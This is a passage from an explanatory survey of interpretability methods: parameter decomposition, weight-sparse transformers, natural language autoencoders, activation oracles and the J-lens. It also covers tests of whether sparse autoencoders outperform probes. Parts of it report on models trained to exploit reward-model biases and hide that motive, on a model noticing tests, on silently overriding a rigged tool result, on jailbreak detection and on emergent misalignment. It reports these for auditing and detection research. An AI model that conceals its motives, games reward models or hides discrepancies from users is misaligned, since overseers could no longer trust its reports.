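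SPD recovered the pentagon's five columns with lengths within 1% of the true ones. It also handled a three-layer network, which APD could not. On the network with 100 functions, APD had split the matrix that carries the neurons' outputs back to the residual stream into about 100 components, one per function, while SPD treated it as a single block that every input uses. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because of a badly chosen *k*. They had been unsure of the right answer themselves, so the true mechanisms can be uncertain even in a toy network.

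### A language model with 67 million parameters

The largest language model that researchers appear to have decomposed throughout has four layers and 67 million parameters, about half as many as GPT-2 small. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed the 28 million parameters outside its token embeddings. Their method, VPD, adds an adversary to SPD. Random changes to thousands of subcomponents mostly cancel out, so the adversary searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal does the most damage.

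The decomposition allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. An average token needs 205 of them. Each subcomponent consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, so those 205 amount to at most 3% of the weights. But all 10,000 together contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, about as many as the weights they describe. The decomposition therefore gives a shorter description of what happens on one input, but not of the whole network.

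| What remains switched on | Loss | Share of training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| The important ones, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the important ones | 2.94 | 12% |

The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss. The corresponding figure for the GPT-4 autoencoder, which replaced only a single layer, was about 10%. VPD replaces every layer at once, which is impressive, but the model is tiny and the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

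The decomposition withstands only a weak adversary. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the divergence between the altered and original predictions, which is 0 if they are identical. It was 0.83 when the adversary had 20 search steps and 25 when it had 160. At 25, the altered model gives almost no probability to tokens that were likely under the original. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because an adversary can exploit random noise in parts that really are inactive, but they can't yet say how much robustness is enough.

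VPD resists splitting a feature into more pieces when given more capacity, a test that sparse autoencoders fail. An autoencoder can always improve its reconstruction of the weekday circle by placing more latents around it. A VPD decomposition that placed 28 subcomponents around the circle and marked only the nearest one as important would fail, because the other 27 must be harmless at any strength, and switching them on would add extra vectors that ruin the output. Across an eightfold range of capacity, VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents, whereas transcoders used nearly all the latents they were given.

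The method also works on attention. In one layer, several heads attend to recent tokens. One subcomponent of the query weights and one of the key weights, each spread across heads, produce much of this behaviour. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens. Someone studying one head at a time would have found several partial copies of this mechanism.

To test whether they could control the model's behavior, they hand-edited a subcomponent that helps complete emoticons so that the model would end them with "o". This worked, but training a small adjustment to the same matrix on 947 examples did it with fewer side effects. They had also chosen emoticons because few subcomponents seemed to be involved.

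In *Linkpost: Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the developers say the approach is more or less ready for models people care about. That seems optimistic, because each training step runs the whole model with altered weights and searches for harmful combinations, and another Transformer has to learn to predict the importances. The developers also acknowledge that the method would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if every token used all of them.

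### Training with almost every weight at zero

Parameter decomposition has to untangle a network after ordinary training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to prevent the tangling during training. They trained small Transformers on Python code, and after every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about 1 in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models.

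A neuron in a sparse-weight model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so spreading a concept over many coordinates uses up scarce connections. Rotating the residual stream makes no difference in an ordinary Transformer, but here it would make zero weights nonzero, so individual coordinates are more likely to mean something.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. To find a circuit, they learned which neurons, attention channels and residual coordinates they could freeze at their average values while keeping the task loss at 0.15. They compared circuits in sparse models with those in dense models, which have the usual nonzero weights. When the two models had equal loss on ordinary text, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections.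 Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

### How a sparse model closes a quotation

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. The first MLP writes two numbers at the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark and acts as a detector. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. When the string is about to end, an attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark.
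3. The head copies the second number to the current position, where a positive value favours a double mark and a negative value a single one.

Suppose, for illustration, that the opening quotation mark gets an attention score of 5 and ten other tokens each get 0. The quotation mark then receives 94% of the attention. If the value copied from it is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single mark, the head outputs 0.94 or −0.94, and the sign determines the answer.

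This account explains every part of the circuit, which is unusual for a language model. But the two neurons and two attention channels at the circuit's centre have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses only 9 of them. Some of the nodes also respond to other things in the training data. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day of work on each.

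A circuit for closing nested lists helped predict an error the model makes. The model must choose between one closing bracket and two, and it estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 from a flat list with one opening bracket among 10 tokens. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones. Tests confirmed that it does, and that dense models of similar ability make the same mistake.

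### What the zeros cost

At a fixed total number of weights, making more of them zero gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model improves both if the same number of nonzero weights is spread over more neurons. However, width takes a lot of compute. Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as equally capable dense ones. They also had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

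Sparse networks are inefficient partly because of hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip does about 989 trillion operations per second when it multiplies solid blocks of numbers and about 60 trillion on other work, and weights scattered among zeros don't form solid blocks. Training is also inefficient because it has to calculate updates for the zero weights, in case one of them should replace a weight in use. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues don't expect these models ever to match dense ones in efficiency.

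In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says that having to train a new model is a downside, but his team accepted it because the new training makes the circuits clean. They wanted to study clean circuits, not to replace commercial models.

### Small circuits that the model doesn't use

A small, readable circuit can still be wrong. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiments on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, but several checks gave poor results.

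One task was to continue a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she", and pruning found a circuit of about 10 nodes that did this. Drori then changed the right answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. Pruning still found a circuit, with about 30 nodes, that was right over 95% of the time. The model had no reason to learn this nonsensical task, so pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do something else.

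Another task was to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with the right pronoun, in this case "him". The two names always had opposite genders in the pruning examples, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. One full model was still right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first name. Yet many of the pruned circuits got nearly all of those cases wrong. The pruning runs differed only in their random seeds.

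Drori replaced deleted activations with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, which may give more faithful circuits. But with averages the pronoun circuit had around 100 nodes, so some of the apparent simplicity may come from a lenient test. Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training. In a comment under the post, a developer of parameter decomposition reports similar failures with that method and recommends the same remedy, which is to remove random or adversarial subsets of the unused parts instead of all of them at once.

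*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) avoids pruning. It describes an automated system that tries to explain single weights on the full range of training text, with no task chosen in advance. The system could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but not in dense ones. Because the explanations don't depend on a task, they can't result from a circuit search overfitting to one. They still have to be combined into an account of what the model does.

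### A model with an answer key

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Its weights are ordinary, but only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP can be active on a token. In a test where a language model used a neuron's description to predict when that neuron would be active, these neurons scored 0.87, compared with 0.61 for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 0.5 for guessing. For 14 of 15 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons kept at least 95% of the full model's probability for the right next word. The median circuit had 12 neurons.

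The output of each MLP is by construction a sum of 8 known vectors, so Korznikov and colleagues could check whether other methods recover them. A transcoder's closest latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 to the true vectors, compared with 0.47 for a sparse autoencoder. The transcoder did better, but a similarity of 0.71 still means an angle of about 45 degrees. Both methods had also been given the correct number of neurons and the correct number active, which they would not have on an ordinary model.

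They also trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse MLPs. A typical dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons, including unrelated ones for body parts and for expressions of time. This is a clear example of superposition in a network trained on language. However, the dense MLP had to copy a sparse one eight times as wide. The result therefore shows that compression can produce mixed neurons, but not that ordinary training produces them for the same reason.

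### Do sparse circuits describe dense models?

The best sign that dense models might use the same mechanisms as sparse ones is the bracket error, which researchers found by reading a sparse circuit and then saw in dense models too. Sparse and dense models also tend to predict the same tokens poorly. But shared errors are only weak evidence that the mechanisms match. A dense model could fail on long lists for some other reason, and networks that add modulo 113 can give the same answers by methods that differ in detail.

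Gao and colleagues therefore tried to connect the two. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a "bridge" before every attention and MLP layer to translate activations from one model to the other. Training also includes mixed runs, which start in one model and switch to the other partway through. These runs are trained to match the dense model's predictions, which pushes the sparse model to do similar work at each layer.

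They then edited the sparse model and translated the edit to the dense model. When they changed the coordinate that records the quote type, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both cases were hand-picked and came from a four-layer model. Like other steering results, they don't show that the dense model uses the same circuit.

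Training only the attention to be sparse may be a compromise that takes less compute. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a way to do this to an already trained model without raising its loss. The computation for a task then concentrates in a few heads and connections. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests that many attention patterns in ordinary models are unnecessary, since performance hardly changes without them. But the extra training alters the model and may move the task to different heads, so a researcher studying the original would have to check whether the same heads matter there.

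For the largest models, Gao and colleagues suggest building a bridged sparse model for only a narrow set of inputs, such as those that involve deception or refusal. That would save a lot of compute. To study deception, though, researchers would first have to collect inputs on which the dense model actually deceives, and the sparse model would cover only the kinds of deception they had thought of.

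## Can a language model put another model's internal state into words?

Latents, neurons and weight components all need labels before people can interpret them, and even a short prompt can involve hundreds. A quicker approach is to train a language model to describe an activation directly in English. However, these descriptions are hard to check because nobody has a correct one to compare them with.

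*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published in May 2026 by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, introduces a method that can be trained without correct descriptions of activations. One copy of a model learns to turn an activation into text, and another learns to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Together they form a natural language autoencoder (NLA). If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must carry much of the same information.

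### From activation to text and back

The activation *h* comes from the residual stream at one token, typically about two-thirds of the way through the model. The verbalizer, which writes the text, gets a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with *h* inserted where the embedding of one token would normally go. It writes an explanation *z* of four or five short passages. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that *h* came from. It reads *z* and produces an estimate of *h*, which we can write as *R*(*z*). Training minimises

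loss = average of |*h* − *R*(*z*)|²

over many activations and explanations. Variance explained compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, variance explained is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

Nothing in the loss rewards readable English, and in early experiments some runs drifted into garbled text while their reconstructions improved. The training procedure is designed to prevent this:

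1. **Warm start.** Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. Variance explained reaches about 0.3 to 0.4.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** The verbalizer writes explanations, and each one earns a reward of −|*h* − *R*(*z*)|². If three explanations of the same activation give errors of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, training makes explanations like the first more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the warm-start version keeps the writing close to normal English.
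3. **Regression.** Meanwhile, the reconstructor keeps learning to predict the activations from the new explanations.

The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance. For Google's open Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning raised this fraction from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 H100 chips.

### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Lindsey and colleagues had found that Haiku 3.5 plans the rhyme "rabbit" before it starts the second line of a couplet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the same first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the NLA explanation at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. To test whether this reflected a plan, they:

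1. edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese";
2. ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted, giving Δ = *R*(edited) − *R*(original);
3. added Δ to the model's real activation at the line break, rescaled to a fraction α of that activation's length.

The subtraction is useful because both versions share most of the explanation, including any mistakes in it, and the shared part should largely cancel. When α was 0.5 or more, Opus stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited text had no effect on Opus. The same replacement worked on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the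 layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

Since the edited text contains the word "mouse", Δ might simply make that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers earn a reward. Opus nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered Opus with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often. They take this as evidence that the explanation captured what the model believed about the reward.

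Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, suggest a weaker reading, in which the vector acts like an extra sentence in the prompt warning that even numbers are penalised. Such a warning would change the answer whether or not the original activation represented a belief, and the experiment doesn't rule out this reading. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

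### Replies in Russian and a hidden motive

NLAs have been most convincing as a source of ideas that researchers then check in other ways. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The NLA explanations suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was really a native speaker of that language. In one case, the explanations mentioned Russian before the prompt mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five transcripts, the explanations mentioned the language of the reply well before it began, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

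This made the researchers suspect faulty training data, and they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language. The discovery strongly supports the explanations, because anyone can read the training data without an NLA.

They also tested whether NLAs help an auditor find a hidden motive. The target was a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which grade answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned from made-up documents that reward models give such recipes higher scores. The auditor, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent, had to find the motive behind the odd behaviours without seeing the target's training data.

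| Auditor's tools | Runs that found the motive |
|---|---|
| With an NLA | 12% to 15% |
| Without an NLA, even with other interpretability tools | Under 3% |

These figures come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The auditor succeeded at least four times as often with an NLA, but still failed at least 85% of the time. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the auditor found.

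The text used to train the NLA didn't include the made-up documents. But the NLA began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of them. The choice of layer also mattered. The researchers chose one just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a relevant feature. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Someone auditing a model with an unknown problem wouldn't have such a finding to help them choose a layer.

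### The white jacket

The explanation in the rhyme experiment also included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which has nothing to do with the prompt. NLAs often invent details like this, which is called confabulation. To study it, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Haiku 4.5 extract claims about the input text from explanations and check them against the text. A substantial share were false, and this share stayed about the same throughout training. But the errors followed some patterns:

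- Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names, quotations or other details.
- Most false claims were at least related to the text. Given a passage about Korean historical records, an explanation might name a source that the passage doesn't mention.
- A claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the explanations for several nearby tokens.
- Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though this was too noisy to settle individual cases.

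These patterns help readers interpret an explanation's claims about the text, but claims about what the model is thinking are much harder to check. For instance, the explanations for 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, indicated that Opus 4.6 knew it was being tested, compared with under 1% for real conversations. The rate tended to fall when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, and rose when they steered the model towards thinking it was in a test. Šekrst and Geld point out that a representation of "this prompt looks artificial" could produce the same results without any belief about being tested.

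### Why good reconstruction isn't enough

A false claim can survive training. Suppose, for example, that an activation records that a passage is about a Korean king, but not which one. An explanation that names the wrong king may lead the reconstructor to the same estimate as one that names the right king, so both get the same reward. The wrong name may even get more reward than no name, because it still conveys the theme. This would fit Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' finding that deleting a false but relevant claim hurts reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one. The warm start probably adds to the problem, because the verbalizer learns to imitate Claude's summaries, which quote specific details.

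*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested how much the details of an explanation affect reconstruction in a publicly released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B. The NLA's reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto then replaced 1,517 specific claims with false alternatives, and only about 2% of these changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The 2% is a lower bound, because a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the main test misses claims at the same rate, the true figure would still be under 10%. Paraphrasing an explanation hardly affected the score, but hiding its content words ruined it, so the score depends mostly on the gist.

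*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) ran a similar test by comparing whole explanations. The reconstructor ranked an activation's own explanation above one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. But it ranked the original above a copy with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time. With a sample of 35, that is about 1.5 standard errors above chance. The test treats the NLA's original explanation as true, so confabulations in it could have lowered the score. On the other hand, the reconstructor could compare its estimates with the real activation, which a human reader can't do.

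Šekrst and Geld describe the general problem as the difference between identifying something and explaining it. A passport number identifies a person but doesn't describe them. Similarly, an explanation can contain enough information to pick out an activation but be wrong about what the activation does.

In the worst case, the two copies could develop a private code. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial data whose contents were fully known, and in all five standard runs the reconstructor came to rely on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor could make little use of that wording. NLAs for real language models show less sign of this. Translating explanations into French reduced the Claude NLAs' accuracy only slightly, and Denamganaï found that having an unrelated model rewrite explanations also did little damage.

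An explanation can also be true but incomplete. With variance explained of 0.6 to 0.8, the reconstruction misses 20% to 40% of the variation, which could include something important. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden backdoor.

Several researchers are trying to make descriptions more reliable. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the source text from an activation, then has a separate model answer questions about that text. This recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist than the strongest alternative, and up to 9.3 points more of the details. People can inspect the reconstructed text, but they can't learn from it what the model was planning. Dingeto instead trains the target model to keep chosen facts easy for a probe to read, so that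 the probe can catch false claims about them. This worked on a model with 160 million parameters, but someone has to choose the facts in advance.

### Asking questions about an activation

Researchers with a specific question about a model's activations can use an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer such questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a system prompt, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words just before or after the activations. Every example had a known correct answer, so training needed no reconstructor. Training took only 10 hours on one H100 chip for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3.

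The researchers then applied the oracles to fine-tuned versions of the same models, although the activations used in training came only from the original versions. In one test, a model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, open models had learned facts about fictional people. Given activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name, the oracles recovered a fact about that person about 14% of the time.

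Like NLAs, oracles often make things up, and they answer even when they have little information. The question can also suggest an answer. If someone asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, an oracle might say yes because it sounds plausible. An NLA gets no such hint, so its mentioning Russian is better evidence. The researchers also doubt they would have thought to ask that question.

An oracle may also infer the original text from the activations and answer from that, without using any information about the model's reasoning. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to discourage this by training oracles on questions about a model's later reasoning, chosen to be hard to answer from the text so far. This and other changes raised the average score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, but the improved oracles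 still hallucinated frequently.

Bauer and colleagues also suggest asking the same question several times. On a secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they accepted an answer only if at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3% of accepted answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases passed. For 1,000 questions, that means about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, instead of 466 right and 534 wrong. The agreement rule filters out unstable guesses, but it can't catch a mistake that the oracle makes every time.

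### Reading words with a single matrix

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, doesn't need another language model to write a description. Shone and Dunlap used it to read the output vectors of neurons, but it can also read a whole activation. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate one matrix for each layer ℓ:

*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final layer, position *t*′) / ∂*h*(layer ℓ, position *t*)

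The average covers 1,000 prompts and all positions *t*′ from *t* onwards, so it includes effects on later text. The matrix gives token scores for an activation as it does for a neuron's output vector. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model produce.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 show "spider", although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the activation's spider component with an ant component, the top answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, swaps like this produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

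A few of these word directions can describe part of an activation, which Gurnee and colleagues call its J-space component. This component never accounts for more than about 10% of the variance, but it has a disproportionately large effect on what the model reports. When they asked Sonnet to think of something and then name it, replacing the J-space part of the concept with that of another put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest of the concept, which had about 93% of its variance. Removing the strongest J-space directions throughout the middle layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but barely affected sentiment classification and general multiple-choice questions.

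Anthropic's researchers compare the J-space to the brain's global workspace, a small part of its activity that, according to a theory in neuroscience, is available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether language models have experiences. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* argues that the J-lens reveals something significant whether or not this comparison holds.

Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. *JLence*, an independent reimplementation, reproduced the main effects on Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with up to 9 billion parameters. But *J-Lens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that on GPT-2 the method did worse than the simpler logit lens at all 11 layers tested. Very small models may lack the structure that the J-lens is meant to detect, though nobody has shown that this explains the GPT-2 result.

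Averaging also hides effects that depend on context. If a direction raises the score of "France" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the average effect is zero and the lens does not show it. The basic method is also limited to concepts that have a single token.

In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version, the J++ lens, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. They group similar activations, calculate a separate matrix for each group, and combine the matrices using learned weights, which mostly discard groups that give poor readings. They also adopt *R-lens*'s change to the gradient calculation, which makes readings from early layers clearer. The J++ lens finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. But it still uses one matrix per layer, so a direction gets the same reading in every context.

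### A state without its mechanism

An NLA explanation describes one layer at one token and is about 500 tokens long, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript at a single layer would mean generating about 5 million tokens. In practice, researchers read explanations for selected passages and may miss something the model represents elsewhere.

Even a correct description of every state wouldn't show how the model gets from one to the next. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", Opus 4.5 works out 21, then 42, then 49, and the J-lens shows these numbers reaching the top of its ranking in that order in successive layers. This shows the order of the steps but not how the model adds 4 and 17. Lindsey and colleagues needed attribution graphs to discover that Haiku 3.5 adds by two parallel routes.

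The J-lens can also miss a calculation. Models track line length when they continue text with a fixed line width, but Gurnee and colleagues found no numbers in the J-lens readings while a model did this. When they asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where the model broke lines, so the count that controls line breaks must take a route that the lens doesn't show.

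Combining NLA explanations with other methods can fill in some of what the explanations leave out. In one test of Opus 4.6, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph then showed that the model attended to both numbers when it replied, but more strongly to its own answer.

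## Does knowledge of a model's internals outperform simpler methods in practice?

An accurate explanation of a model should help people do something they couldn't do as well without it. According to Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, an overview of this kind of research, people hope that knowing a model's mechanisms will let them predict how it will act in new situations, change its goals safely and audit it with high confidence. Each of these can be tested and scored, and a score is harder to dispute than a judgement about whether a latent looks meaningful.

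The score of a method based on a model's internals is meaningful only when compared with that of the best simple method. To make a model more polite, someone can ask for politeness in the prompt or finetune the model on polite answers. To detect a topic, they can train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input. A probe uses the model's internals, but training one requires only labelled examples, not an understanding of features or circuits. If a probe beats a keyword search, the activations contain useful information. To show that knowing the features helped, a sparse autoencoder has to beat the probe.

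### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of this kind. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. They thought an ordinary probe might learn accidental patterns in its training prompts, such as a phrase that one jailbreak always uses, and then fail on a new jailbreak. A probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to do this, so they tested the probes on jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

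The two kinds of probe are closely related. An ordinary, or dense, probe computes

score = *w*·*x* + *b*

where *x* is the activation vector and *w* a list of learned weights. An autoencoder rewrites *x* as *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *e*, where *e* is whatever it fails to reconstruct. Substituting this gives

score = *f*₁(*w*·*d*₁) + *f*₂(*w*·*d*₂) + … + *w*·*e* + a constant

A dense probe is a weighted sum of the autoencoder's latents, plus a term for the reconstruction error. The autoencoder probe keeps a few of the latents and drops everything else. This helps if the dropped part is mostly accidental patterns, and hurts if it contains information about the concept.

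Smith and colleagues found that probes performed worse when they used sparse autoencoders. The dense probes performed almost perfectly, even on new jailbreaks, according to *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a set of notes on the study. A probe on a single latent couldn't fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the dense probes on new jailbreaks. Dense probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions, which omit only the error term, also did worse on new jailbreaks. Apparently the error term contained some of the information a detector needs. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

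The dense probes performed so well that an autoencoder could hardly have beaten them. It could have matched them, but it did worse on the kind of input where it was supposed to have an advantage. Partly because of this result, Smith and colleagues gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority.

### Scarce data, noisy labels and 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) tested sparse autoencoders on 113 classification datasets, because a single task might be unrepresentative. It focused on difficult conditions: few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. A probe with thousands of weights can easily go wrong under these conditions, so a ready-made list of concepts should be most useful there.

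Kantamneni and colleagues had good reason to want a broad test. Earlier favourable results included using latents to remove bias from a classifier and to stop a model from writing regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. But each of those studies examined one example in detail, and Kantamneni and colleagues note that the baselines varied in rigour.

With 113 datasets, any method will win some of the time, if only by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether adding autoencoder probes to the usual methods improved results overall. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data, then measured it on separate test data. If autoencoder probes were better on a recognisable group of datasets, this procedure would have picked them there and raised the average, but the average did not rise consistently. They also tried using latents to find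 mislabelled examples and misleading patterns in datasets. This looked promising, but simple baselines could do it too. That is a problem for the Google DeepMind study, whose one positive result was finding such patterns.

Newer autoencoder designs reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of active latents, but this improvement may be a poor guide to how useful they are, according to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*.

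The company Goodfire objects that most evaluations used clean, well-labelled data with little difference between training and test sets, and so may underestimate autoencoders in realistic settings. This is a fair description of many benchmarks, but these two studies deliberately included new jailbreaks, bad labels and changed data. Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons also usually do worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

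### Steering against a well-written prompt

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detection and steering in *AxBench*, using Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In the steering test, the model has to follow an instruction while including a given concept in its answer. A language model rates the answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, which are whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and is fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, and a zero on any of them gives 0. This prevents a method from scoring well by making the model just repeat a word for the concept.

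Prompting was the best way to steer the model, followed by finetuning. The best way to detect a concept was to average the activations on text with the concept, subtract the average on text without it, and use the difference as a direction. Autoencoder latents were not competitive at either task, even though the list of concepts came from labels of autoencoder latents.

The labels may explain some of this because, as the lookalike "green" latents showed, they mostly describe when a latent is active rather than what it does. A latent whose label is perfect for detection might therefore be the wrong one to steer with. But anyone who uses an autoencoder has to pick latents somehow, and the simple methods avoid this problem by starting from examples of the concept.

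Neel Nanda reports a similar experience on the Google DeepMind team in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the team's new direction. He says autoencoders do worse than "dumb things like steering vectors and linear probes" when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. But he thinks autoencoders are quite good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. The tests above don't measure this ability, because each starts with a concept that researchers had already chosen.

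### Four teams and a hidden objective

An auditing game does measure this. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden motive of exploiting supposed biases in reward models. The auditors with natural language autoencoders had to find the same kind of motive. Teams of researchers who didn't know about the objective then investigated the model. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) praises the set-up because it tests whether people understand a model's internals and still has a right answer.

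Three of the four teams found the objective. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, attempts to get the model to reveal the objective, and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find it.

The successful teams had both the training data and access to the internals, and the fourth team had neither, so the result doesn't show that access to the internals made the difference. The model had learned its objective partly from made-up documents about reward models, so a team could find strong evidence by reading them. An autoencoder can help someone decide what to look for in a large dataset, and it seems to have done so here, but the game doesn't show that any team needed one. With only four teams, the result could also reflect skill or luck. The later experiment with written explanations isolates the contribution of internals better, because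 the auditor never saw the training data.

### The toxic persona

The most impressive discovery made with autoencoders is probably about emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, starts behaving badly on unrelated subjects. OpenAI researchers investigated why in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained an autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations, finetuned copies of the model on bad advice, and looked for latents that had become more active. They then steered with those latents to see which affected misalignment.

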